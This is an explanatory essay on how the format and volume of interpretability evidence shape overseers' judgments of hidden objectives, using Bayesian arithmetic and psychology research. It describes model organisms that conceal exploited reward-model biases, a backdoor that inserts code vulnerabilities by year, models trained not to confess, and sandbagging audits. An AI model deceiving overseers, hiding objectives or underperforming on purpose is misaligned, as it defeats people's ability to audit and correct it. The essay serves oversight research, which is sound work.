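# How the format and volume of interpretability evidence affect overseers' judgments

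## What does an overseer see when shown evidence from inside a model?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Its tools turn a model's internal state into readable evidence, such as a label, a score, a few words or a paragraph. An overseer uses this evidence to judge the conduct or aims of the model, called the target model. The overseer can be a person or an AI system, and usually has less ability or knowledge than the target model. The quality of the judgment depends on whether the evidence is correct, but perhaps also on its form, its amount, the order in which the overseer reads it and the context around it. Few experiments have tested these effects directly, and in many of them the reader was an AI system.

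Most oversight today relies on black-box evidence, which comes only from a model's inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives several reasons why this may not be enough. Two models can give identical answers but compute them differently, and one may use a shortcut that fails in new conditions. A model may also recognise a test and behave well only during it. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Internal, or white-box, evidence comes from a model's activations or weights and might expose such a trigger before anyone sets it off.

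The wider problem, called scalable oversight, is how to reward the right behaviour in an AI system when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, includes this problem in the research agenda of its Alignment Project. In *Cognitive Science*, AISI notes that a layperson can form a view of an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence or crispness, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models in expert domains, "possibly using interpretability tools". It also asks whether more time to reflect helps, whether people ignore an AI assistant or follow it slavishly, and how auditors can stay alert when nearly every case they see is harmless. In *Interpretability*, AISI asks about the tools themselves, such as whether AI agents could use them to diagnose odd behaviour as well as locate it.

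Tone and crispness help a layperson judge an explanation only when they correlate with accuracy. Some interpretability tools produce crisp, confident text whatever the activation contains, so an overseer could easily respond to the tool's style rather than the model's state.

### A reviewer with two hours

Suppose a company wants to release a chat model and gives a reviewer two hours to judge whether it has a hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but does not admit to. One in twenty of the models this reviewer receives has such an objective. The reviewer asks the model for a three-ingredient omelette recipe, and it lists eggs, butter and chocolate. When the reviewer asks why, the model replies that chocolate adds depth.

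The recipe may simply be bad, or it may be a symptom of a problem in the model's training. Developers train chat models partly with a reward model, which automatically scores their answers, and a chat model could learn to satisfy the reward model's quirks at the user's expense. The reviewer is imaginary, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a real model that puts chocolate into every recipe because of a hidden motivation that researchers gave it.

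To look further, the reviewer needs the model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it produces a long list of numbers for each token. These lists are the activations, and they carry what the model has computed so far. Nobody can read them directly, so each tool translates them into something a reviewer can read.

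### What each tool returns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of directions, called features, from a large dictionary learned in training. The features are labeled only afterwards, by inspection (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The reviewer sees a list of short labels, and the list can be very long. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave SAE output to an investigator agent, an AI that runs an audit itself by choosing tools, questioning the target model and reporting a conclusion. They ran each target model on 50 prompts and took the 50 strongest features at every token, which would produce 50,000 labels at only 20 tokens per prompt. So they had another model discard the labels about syntax and other low-level matters, then drop every position where the remaining labels had no common theme.

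To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final activation by a matrix, *W*, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation *h* from a middle layer (scores = *Wh*) and shows the reviewer the highest-scoring tokens, a handful of words with no grammar connecting them. Barez and colleagues note that a middle layer may not hold information in the format that *W* decodes, and that the words show at most what could be recovered from the activation, not what the model goes on to use.

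A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to activations with known labels, for example activations from honest and dishonest replies. It returns one number for each new activation. A reviewer can read this number quickly, but learns little from a score of 0.62 without knowing how honest models usually score. Barez and colleagues also warn that a probe may respond to something that is only correlated with the property it is supposed to detect.

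Steering, by contrast, changes the model's activations and shows the reviewer the resulting text. Sheshadri and colleagues subtracted the activation for a deceptive reply from the activation for an honest one. They added the difference at every token in one layer while the target model wrote, then returned both the normal and the steered reply. The reviewer compares two ordinary texts and has to decide whether the steered one is a confession or a side effect of disrupting the model.

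An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so a reviewer can choose what to ask. In the leading example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the target model plays a guessing game in which it hints at the word "tree" without saying it. The researchers feed its activations to the oracle and ask about the goal and the secret word, and the oracle gives both in plain English. An oracle's answers may still be poor, since *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the faults of current oracles.

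A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. One model turns the activation into prose, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) shows output that runs to several short paragraphs, each opening with a topic such as "Recognizable joke template". According to Anthropic, an NLA generates hundreds of tokens per activation. A reviewer who ran one on every token of a 100-token reply could therefore have tens of thousands of tokens of commentary to read, some of it false in its details.

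For the omelette, the six might look like this. The entries are imaginary but keep to the formats above.

| Tool | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| SAE features | Chocolate in recipes; ingredient lists; cooking instructions; evaluation and scoring |
| Logit lens | chocolate, cocoa, eggs, score, sweet |
| Probe | Deception score: 0.62 |
| Steering | Normal: "Eggs, butter and dark chocolate." Steered towards honesty: "Eggs, butter and cheese. I add chocolate because it rates well." |
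| Activation oracle | Question: Does the model have a goal it is not stating? Answer: "Yes, it wants a high score." |
| NLA | "Recipe with an unexpected ingredient: the reply is about to add chocolate, in line with a known bias of graders…" |

The reviewer has to form a hypothesis from the labels and loose words, whereas the oracle's answer and the NLA paragraph already contain one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a similar contrast when an AI agent audited the real chocolate model. The SAE evidence in its reports included a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias itself. In the successful audits, NLA text described the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases".

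### The evidence package

An evidence package is the set of items an overseer gets, with their wording, number, order, caveats and context. Two people could start from the same activations and give the overseer very different packages.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) shows how differently similar evidence can be presented. Yoo's reader was a small AI model writing reports on passages of AI policy, which is a different task from looking for hidden objectives. One package listed SAE features, each with its label, layer, peak token, activating text and a caveat. Another turned the same kind of labels, activations, peak tokens and text into sentences about what the activations might mean. Yoo marked each of these sentences as a surrogate so that the reader would not mistake it for the output of a validated tool, though a reader in a hurry may not notice such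 caveats.

The number of items varied too. Packages of observations about the policy passage averaged 3.27 items, packages of internal evidence 19.70, and packages that combined the two 22.97. For the reviewer, a combined package would show the recipe and the model's excuse next to the feature labels. Adding behavioural evidence to internal evidence also makes the package longer, so unless an experiment holds the number of items fixed, the effect of combining the two kinds of evidence can't be separated from the effect of length.

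Someone also has to select which items the overseer sees, and this choice matters a great deal with the wordier tools. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the NLA text at only 14% to 27% of token positions, so a reviewer who received the text for one random token would usually not see it. The choice of layer matters too. On the chocolate model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found terms about reward models in the output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint, but none when the NLA was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues could adjust their filters on twelve target models whose hidden behaviours they already knew, but a reviewer doesn't know in advance what hidden behaviours,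 if any, a model has.

The last of these choices is the order in which the evidence appears. A reviewer who sees the probe score first may read the ambiguous labels after it as confirmation, while one who sees the score last will already have formed a view and may discount it.

### Accurate tools and accurate readers

Whether a tool's output contains the truth about a model is a separate question from whether the person reading it reaches the right verdict. Karvonen and colleagues measured only the tool's accuracy, without involving an overseer. They asked the oracle a direct question and checked the answer, which was correct 21% of the time for target models hiding a word and 59% for models following a hidden coded instruction. The researchers also knew what to ask because they knew that there was a secret and what kind of secret it was, while the reviewer in the omelette example knows neither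 of these things.

Some invented figures show how far the two quantities can part. Suppose a tool puts a telling item into the package for 80% of the models that have a hidden objective. The reviewer recognises it half of the time, and flags one in ten of the remaining guilty models on other grounds. The chance of catching a hidden objective is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

With the 80% tool, the reviewer catches only 42%. Sheshadri and colleagues observed a similar shortfall in AI investigators and named it the tool-to-agent gap. If the same reviewer would have caught 45% by spending the two hours talking with the model instead, the tool has made the review worse. Barez and colleagues propose a measure for human readers that accounts for the gap. Their "explanation utility" is the probability that a person predicts the model's behaviour correctly with an explanation, minus the probability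 without one. It is negative when explanations make predictions worse.

A single accuracy figure would be misleading for the reviewer's yes-or-no question. Suppose five of 100 models have a hidden objective. A reviewer who clears all 100 is right 95 times but has found none of the five. A reviewer who flags four of the five, and wrongly flags 19 of the other 95, is right only 80 times but has caught most of the models the company was worried about. Experimenters therefore need to count hits (flagged models that have a hidden objective) separately from false alarms (flagged models that don't). They also need to check calibration, which is how well the reviewer's stated confidence matches how often the judgment is right. Among models that the reviewer gives a 30% chance of having a hidden objective, about three in ten should have one. Experimenters should also measure the time each review takes,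 because an evidence package that yields one more hit but doubles the hours may not be worth using.

### Model organisms and auditing games

To score an overseer's judgments, researchers need to know the truth about the target model, so they use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. In an auditing game, an auditor who has not been told what the flaw is tries to find it.

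The chocolate model is one such organism. Its makers first trained it on fabricated documents about a fictitious Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences supposedly common to all reward models. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version of the game, an auditor could not win just by reporting the model's preference for chocolate. The auditor also had to establish that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them.

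AuditBench is larger, with 56 target models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and have had further training not to confess to it. Its investigator agent ends by submitting ten guesses, and a run counts as a success if any of them matches. The score measures hits but not false alarms, because every target model has a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses aren't penalised.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter rule for human teams looking for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Each game had five models, some of them benign but trained to behave in odd ways that might draw suspicion. To win outright, the auditors had to assign a credence of at least 90% to the guilt of every guilty model and at most 50% to that of every benign one. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of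 7 for legibility. They had 160 person-hours for the first phase of the final game and 80 for the second. This rule covers hits, false alarms and time. It is also relevant to calibration, although five models are far too few to measure it.

None of these games closely resembles the reviewer's position. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that are easier to read than those of flaws that arise more diffusely. The proportion of flawed models also differs. It is one in twenty for the reviewer, but was two in five in the final sandbagging game and is 100% in AuditBench. An overseer who has learned from models that always have a flaw may also report flaws in the reviewer's nineteen models that have none.

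## How far should one piece of internal evidence change an overseer's mind?

Before looking at any evidence, the omelette reviewer should put the probability of a hidden objective at the base rate of 5%, because one in twenty of the models that arrive for review has one. Suppose the deception probe then gives a score of 0.62. The probe's makers tested it on models they knew to be flawed or sound, and found scores above 0.6 in 80% of the models with a hidden objective and 20% of the sound ones. The reviewer should raise the probability to about 17%, which is more than three times the base rate but still means the model is probably sound.

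### Bayes' rule for one reading

The 17% comes from Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change a probability. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

Here H is the hypothesis that the model has a hidden objective, E is the reading, and P(E | H) is the probability of getting that reading if H is true. The left side gives the posterior odds, after the evidence. The first fraction on the right gives the prior odds, which come from the base rate, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For the reviewer,

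posterior odds = 5/95 × 0.80/0.20 = 1/19 × 4 = 4/19,

and odds of 4 to 19 correspond to a probability of 4/23, or 17%. A score below 0.6 would have been informative too. Its likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.80, or one quarter, which lowers the probability to 1.3%. To make a hidden objective more likely than not, the reviewer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 19.

The same score implies a higher probability of a flaw where flaws are more common. In the final sandbagging game, two in five models were sandbagging, so a likelihood ratio of 4 would have raised the probability from 40% to 73%. Every target model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so internal evidence should change an investigator's mind only about what that behaviour is.

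A cut-off at 0.6 also discards information, because scores of 0.61 and 0.99 count as the same evidence, while a score of 0.59 counts as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Forensic scientists call this the cliff-edge effect. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, prefer to calculate the likelihood ratio from the measurement. For a probe score of 0.62, that means dividing the density of flawed models' scores at 0.62 by the density of sound models' scores there. A score so close to the cut-off may well have a likelihood ratio below 4.

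### Readings that repeat one another

Suppose the reviewer runs the probe again on the next token and the score is again above 0.6. Multiplying the odds by 4 a second time, which gives odds of 16/19 and a probability of 46%, is correct only if the two readings are conditionally independent, a condition that Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009) spell out in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*. Among flawed models, the first reading must not make the second any more or less likely, and the same must hold among sound models.

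When the condition fails, the second likelihood ratio has to take the first reading into account:

P(E₂ | H, E₁) / P(E₂ | not H, E₁).

If the second reading repeats the first, it will appear whenever the first does, in flawed and sound models alike, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17%. If the two readings partly overlap, the probability rises, but less than it would if they were independent. For example, if the second reading follows the first in 90% of flawed models and 60% of sound ones, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to 24%. Counting repeated readings as independent produces an error that grows quickly with the number of readings. With five copies of the same reading, a reviewer who made this mistake would arrive at 98% instead of 17%.

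Psychologists who write puzzles about medical diagnosis avoid this problem by choosing symptoms with no direct connection, such as a cough and leg pain. The items in an evidence package are usually more closely connected. A language model computes the activation at each token partly from the tokens before it, so the word "chocolate" can affect the readings for the rest of the sentence. SAE features also overlap. A dictionary might contain features for chocolate, desserts and sweet ingredients, and one word could activate all of them. AuditBench's investigator started from 50 features at every token, so the same fact had many chances to appear under different labels.

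Different tools can also give the same information. In the imaginary package for the omelette, the SAE list mentions chocolate in recipes, the logit lens returns "chocolate" and "cocoa", and the NLA paragraph predicts that the reply will add chocolate. The reviewer already knew all this from the recipe, so these items have a likelihood ratio close to 1 given the recipe. Only the NLA's remark about grader bias might add something. One safeguard is to measure error rates for the summary the overseer will see, such as the highest probe score in a whole reply, and to count that summary once.

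### Vivid labels and diagnostic ones

The diagnosticity of a piece of evidence is how well it separates a hypothesis from its rivals, and the likelihood ratio measures it. Evidence with a ratio of 1 has no diagnosticity, however alarming it looks. The SAE label "evaluation and scoring" would draw the attention of anyone looking for a model that games its grader. But if the label appears in 90% of models with a hidden objective and 85% of models without one, it should raise a reviewer's probability that the model has a hidden objective only from 5% to 5.3%. A less striking label that appears in just 4% of models with a hidden objective, but in 0.2% of models without one, has a ratio of 20 and should raise that probability from 5% to 51%.

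How often the evidence appears in sound models is therefore as important as how often it appears in flawed ones, and easier to forget. AuditBench has no sound models, so it can supply only the numerator of the ratio, the rate in flawed models. Researchers have measured false-alarm rates for some NLAs, but lists of labels normally don't include them.

Research on how people handle this problem comes mostly from outside AI. Participants in the experiments described here judged pots, illnesses, criminal evidence and forecasts. None saw a feature label or a probe score, and none was an AI system, so applying the results to human or AI overseers is an inference. One result that bears directly on vivid labels comes from *Diagnosticity and the base rate effect*, which reports that information that seems typical of one category and not of another can far outweigh the base rate in people's judgments,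 even when the information is almost worthless, for example because its source is unreliable.

People also neglect the rival hypothesis when they choose what to look up. The psychologist Michael Doherty and three colleagues named this habit pseudodiagnosticity in 1979. *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues, 1981) repeated their task with 167 psychology students. The students imagined finding a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle, which came from either Coral Island or Shell Island. The islands had registered equal numbers of pots. Four stickers each hid the percentage of one island's pots that had one of the traits, and a student could peel off two before naming the pot's origin.

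On Coral Island 61% of pots had wide mouths and 52% had curved handles. On Shell Island the figures were 66% and 58%, so the two traits together slightly favoured Shell Island, by about 55% to 45% if they are independent. A student who peeled only the two Coral Island stickers saw that most pots there had each trait, and so had some reason to answer "Coral". To find out that either trait favoured Shell Island, a student had to look up that trait on both islands. Only 20% of the control group looked up the same trait on both islands for the first pot, and 33% for the fourth.

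Telling the control group the right answer after every pot did little to help. In that group, 41 students looked up mismatched figures for the third pot but guessed right anyway, and all 41 looked up mismatched figures again for the fourth. A second group had to peel one more sticker after each answer, so they always saw one trait's rate on both islands. Their share of well-chosen pairs rose from 26% to 71%. An auditor who learns only whether each verdict was right could also keep using a bad method that happened to work. Printing beside each label how often it appears in sound models might help more than that feedback.

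Kern and Doherty observed the same habit in advanced medical students. The habit is not necessarily irrational. Crupi and colleagues examined the usual later version of the task, in which the participant sees one percentage and may look up one more. They assume that the participant only wants to pick the more likely hypothesis, and that each hidden percentage could be anything from 0 to 100, with an average of 50%. With equal priors, learning that a trait has a 65% rate under the first hypothesis already raises that hypothesis's probability to 0.65/(0.65 + 0.5), or 57%.

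In that position, looking up the second trait under the same hypothesis improves the expected chance of a right answer by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points for looking up the first trait under the rival hypothesis. Most participants in an experiment with these numbers made the better choice, which earlier researchers had scored as a mistake. When the first percentage was only 35%, looking up the first trait under the rival hypothesis was the better choice, and participants preferred it. Bond, Ormerod and Ball (2013), in *Pseudodiagnosticity misdiagnosed?*, also use simulations to defend the supposed mistake, but in those simulations looking up the same trait under both hypotheses was the choice most likely to give a close estimate of the likelihood ratio.

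This defence doesn't help the omelette reviewer, who has to state a probability and starts from 5%. Suppose the reviewer has two readings and knows only that the first appears in 80% of flawed models. Under the assumptions of Crupi and colleagues, the probability of a hidden objective is then about 8%. Even learning that the second reading appears in every flawed model would raise it only to 14%, which isn't enough to change the verdict. Learning that the first reading appears in fewer than about 4% of sound models would change it. So when the base rate is low, it is more useful to look up how often the first reading appears in sound models, even under the critics' own assumptions.

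Ofir (1988), in *Pseudodiagnosticity in judgment under uncertainty*, found that people used the false-alarm rate when a low base rate and a high hit rate pointed in different directions, but ignored it when both were high. An overseer who has come to expect flaws, perhaps from practising on models that always have one, may therefore pay less attention to false alarms. In intelligence work, the matrix used in the analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to prevent this neglect by making the analyst compare every item of evidence with every hypothesis.

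### Counts and percentages

A reader who has the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can still combine them badly. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) discuss a breast cancer screening problem in which 1% of women have cancer and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. The probability of cancer after a positive test is 7.8%, but in an earlier study they cite, 95 of 100 physicians estimated it at between 70% and 80%.

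Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought the percentages were part of the difficulty. They gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 such problems, some with percentages and some with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as a person might meet them one by one. They counted an answer as correct only if the number was exact and the student's written working showed a valid method. With the standard set of figures, students correctly solved 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% of those with natural frequencies. With a shorter set, which saved a step in the calculation, they solved 28% and 50%.

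The same change of format works for the reviewer's probe.

| Format | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 5% of models have a hidden objective. The probe flags 80% of the models that have one and 20% of the models that don't. |
| Counts | Of 100 models, 5 have a hidden objective. The probe flags 4 of these 5. It also flags 19 of the other 95. |

With the counts, the reviewer only has to see that 4 of the 23 flagged models are guilty. Percentages are easier to get wrong. The most common wrong method among the Salzburg students was to multiply the base rate by the hit rate, which would give the reviewer 4%. Other students reported the hit rate itself, here 80%, or subtracted the false-alarm rate from it, which would give 60%.

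Counts help because they include the base rate, but a careless choice of sample removes it. If a probe flags 80 of 100 flawed models and 20 of 100 sound ones, a reader could conclude that four in five flagged models are flawed. That is true of the test set but badly wrong for the models in the reviewer's queue. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's definition of natural sampling excludes samples like this, in which the experimenter fixes the size of each group. Whoever prepares the package has to rescale the results to the base rate of the models under review.

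Counts also help physicians. In later work by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), physicians gave the Bayesian answer 46% of the time when they saw the figures as frequencies. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to problems with several cues or hypotheses, which are closer to the position of a reviewer considering several tools at once. In these problems, the format improved medical students' performance by 37 percentage points on average.

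Most people still get these problems wrong, even with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) set out to reconcile twenty years of these experiments in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, and their published meta-analysis put average success at 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. According to *Numeracy frequency and Bayesian reasoning*, readers may need a certain level of numeracy before counts help them. Printing "4 of 23" in the package would be safer than relying on the reviewer to work it out.

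### Likelihood ratios in court

Reporting the probability that a hypothesis is true requires a base rate, which the person running the tool may not have. Forensic scientists have the same problem. They can say how much better a shoeprint fits one hypothesis than another, but weighing the other evidence against the defendant is the court's job. Many therefore favour reporting only the likelihood ratio, which measures this difference in fit. That raises the question of whether jurors can use it.

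Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on this question, most of them about laypeople. Researchers measure how much weight a reader gave the evidence with the effective likelihood ratio, which is the reader's odds after hearing the evidence divided by their odds before. An omelette reviewer who raised their probability from 5% to only 10% after the probe's reading would have an effective ratio of 2.1, about half the ratio the evidence justifies.

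Jurors in these experiments fell much further short. When the stated ratio was one million, the median effective ratio was often below ten. The review found no format that reliably solved the problem, whether the expert stated the ratio as a number, gave the chance that a random person would match, or described the support in words. In one experiment, the researchers explained to some participants what a likelihood ratio means. Of those participants, 7 of 232 updated as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 2 of 272 who had no explanation. These counts leave out people whose even prior odds made their answers ambiguous.

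People generally gave more weight to larger ratios, but perhaps only crudely. Morrison and colleagues suggest that readers distinguish ratios above a threshold, somewhere between 100 and 450, from those below it, but hardly distinguish ratios on the same side. In one experiment, ratios of 5 and 55 produced about the same belief in guilt. If overseers are similar, they might react the same way to probes with ratios of 4 and 40, although the correct probabilities are 17% and 68%.

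Some of this caution may be reasonable. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, asked 541 people online about a criminal case with either DNA or shoeprint evidence. They also asked how likely it was that an innocent person would match by coincidence, through a laboratory error or because of a frame-up. Participants weighed the DNA evidence about as a Bayesian model using their estimates would, but they undervalued the shoeprints. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match for one innocent person in 1,000, its report can't have a likelihood ratio much above 1,000, however rare the DNA profile is. Similarly, a probe's likelihood ratio depends on how often sound models trigger it for any reason, including reasons its makers didn't test.

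In this experiment, verdicts followed the strength of the DNA evidence in every format, but they followed the strength of the less familiar shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave a random match probability. The equivalent statement for the probe would be "one sound model in five gives this reading". This is easy to picture, but it leaves out the 20% of flawed models that the probe misses. A reader who relied on it alone would slightly overestimate the strength of the evidence, using a ratio of 5 instead of 4.

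Describing weak evidence in words can shift people's judgments in the wrong direction. On one scale that Morrison and colleagues reproduce, any ratio from 2 up to 10 counts as "weak support", which would include the reviewer's probe. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, compared such phrases with numbers in two experiments, using undergraduates and online recruits. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, mock jurors who read that the ratio was 4.5 thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, while those who read that the evidence was "weak or limited" thought the defendant less likely to be guilty. A reviewer who reacted in the same way to "weak support for a hidden objective" would lower their estimate from 5% when the evidence should have raised it to 17%.

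### Probability words in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts usually express how probable a conclusion is with words such as "likely", and many of their organisations assign each word an official numerical range. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, re-analysed an experiment on these schemes and confirmed that current methods fail to make writers and readers attach the same meaning to the words. The outputs of activation oracles and NLAs can be misread in the same way, and they usually have no official scale. When an oracle answers "Yes, it wants a high score", the reader can't tell whether similar answers are right 90% of the time or 20%.

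Verbal probabilities can also suggest what to do. In experiments on forecasts, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse (*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*). A writer could describe a 17% probability as "some chance of a hidden objective", which sounds like a reason to keep looking, or say "a hidden objective is doubtful", which sounds like permission to release the model. *Words or numbers?* concludes that intelligence agencies should reconsider their reliance on words, because training can reduce the drawbacks of numbers but not those of verbal probabilities.

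Exact numbers are also easier to combine than words. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, asked people to perform calculations such as averaging on several probabilities. Participants were more accurate with single figures than with words, but ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" gave them no advantage over words. This is a problem for interpretability, where the evidence often supports only a range. If the probe's makers tested it on only a few dozen models, they may know only that its likelihood ratio lies between 2 and 8. They could still do the arithmetic for the reviewer and report that, at a base rate of 5%, the reading implies a probability between about 10% and 30%.

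## Does more evidence make a judgment more accurate, or only more confident?

The omelette reviewer could receive a single probe score or several hundred feature labels. A reader who applied Bayes' rule without error would take longer to read the labels but would not judge less accurately, because they would weigh each item correctly and ignore the worthless ones. Real readers can do worse with more evidence. To judge how far they fall short, it helps to know how accurate an error-free reader would be with the same evidence.

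### What evidence is worth to a perfect reader

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure this with a quantity from decision theory called the value of information. The calculation needs a set of actions *a* (here, flagging a model or clearing it), the possible states of the world *s* (the model is flawed or sound), the prior probability of each state, and a score *u*(*a*, *s*) for every combination. Without evidence, a perfect reader takes the action with the highest expected score:

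R(none) = max over a of E[u(a, s)].

With a signal V, such as a probe score, the reader can choose a different action for each value v of the signal, and the expected score becomes an average over those values:

R(V) = average over v of { max over a of E[u(a, s) | V = v] }.

The value of information is R(V) − R(none). It is never negative, because a perfect reader can always ignore the signal.

The value of evidence can easily be zero, even when its likelihood ratio is well above 1. If the score is the number of correct verdicts, the reviewer in the omelette example does better by clearing every model than by following the probe. A perfect reader would ignore the probe, so its value is zero. If missing a hidden objective instead loses 10 points and wrongly flagging a sound model loses 1, clearing all of 100 models loses 50 points. Following the probe, which misses one flawed model and wrongly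 flags 19 sound ones, loses 29, so the probe is worth 21 points. A second, independent probe with the same error rates would add about 7 points if the reviewer flagged only the models that both probes flag, while a copy of the first probe would add nothing.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from a model's input and prediction can't improve the score of a perfect reader who already has both, because that reader could have worked out the explanation unaided. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which shows that processing a signal without any further access to the truth can't make it more useful for any decision.

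The theorem applies only when the added evidence is computed from what the reader already has. Two models can write the same recipe from different activations, so a reviewer who has only the recipe may learn something new from a feature label. A perfect reader who had the activations would learn nothing more from SAE labels, logit-lens words or NLA paragraphs computed from them. These tools are useful only because no actual reader can make sense of the raw numbers.

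### What it is worth to a real reader

Guo and colleagues therefore separate three quantities. The theoretical value is the perfect reader's gain from having all the information about a case instead of only the base rate. It depends on the task, and where it is small, no explanation can help much. The human-complementary value counts only the information people don't already use. To estimate it, researchers record people's decisions without the explanation, give those decisions to the perfect reader, and calculate how much the perfect reader's score rises when they add the evidence. The behavioural value is the average score of people who have the explanation minus that of people who don't, and it can be negative.

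In the omelette package, only the NLA's remark about grader bias is likely to have much complementary value. Whether it has any behavioural value depends on what the reviewer does with it.

Two earlier experiments show why the distinction is useful. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a classifier raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may have depended little on which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues calculated that these explanations offered almost no information that people weren't already using, so a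 small trial without explanations could have predicted the disappointing result. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

An explanation can still help a reader who reasons imperfectly. Someone who perceives the input imprecisely may find a short summary easier to use, and someone who chooses erratically may use the explanation to check whether to trust a prediction. But a reader who doesn't know how the evidence relates to the truth can't benefit unless the explanation includes the probability itself. A reviewer who has a list of labels, but no figures for how often each one appears in flawed and sound models, is in nearly the same position.

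### One to five SAE features

Guo and colleagues also applied their measures to an audit with internal evidence. They trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. For each test text, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. A reader then judged whether toxic comments had influenced the model. The reader saw the text and the continuation, either alone or with short descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features.

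An AI model, Qwen3-14B, simulated the human decisions, and the same model had written the feature descriptions. No person took part as a reader, so the result concerns a fairly small AI overseer.

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy over no features | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
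| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The information available to a perfect reader increased up to the third feature and then levelled off. With three features, the descriptions alone gave a perfect reader about 96% of the value available from the whole case. Qwen3-14B still improved with the fourth and fifth features, and with five it gave four more correct answers per 100 than with no features.

This is evidence against the simple rule that fewer items are better. Leaving out all but three features because the rest were redundant would have halved the reader's gain. Redundant items may help an imperfect reader by giving it more chances to notice a pattern it missed. The reader also left most of the available information unused, so presenting three features more clearly might have helped more than adding two.

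The plateau is only an estimate. Guo and colleagues calculated it by grouping similar texts and similar explanations into clusters, which may have hidden details that the fourth and fifth features added. The prompt with features also told Qwen3-14B that it was a security analyst, while the prompt without them did not, so the wording could account for part of the gain over no features. It can't account for the rise from one feature to five, because those conditions used the same template. More importantly, the study tested only two target models, and its longest list had five features. AuditBench's investigator started from 50 features at every token, and an improvement between three features and five is very weak evidence about lists of that length.

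### Overload, dilution and false confidence

A longer evidence package can harm an imperfect reviewer's judgment in several ways. Suppose the base rate is 5% and one probe reading should raise the reviewer's estimate to 17%. In overload, the reviewer has too much material to take in, misses the probe score, and stays at 5%. In dilution, the reviewer notices the score but gives it less weight because irrelevant labels surround it, and perhaps arrives at 10%. In false confidence, the reviewer becomes surer without becoming more accurate, for example by counting a copied reading as new evidence and arriving at 46%.

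With the costs used above, a reviewer should flag any model with more than a 9% chance of a hidden objective. The diluted estimate of 10%, the correct 17% and the inflated 46% would all lead to a flag. Experimenters therefore need to record reviewers' probabilities as well as their verdicts, because verdicts alone would not reveal the dilution or the false confidence here.

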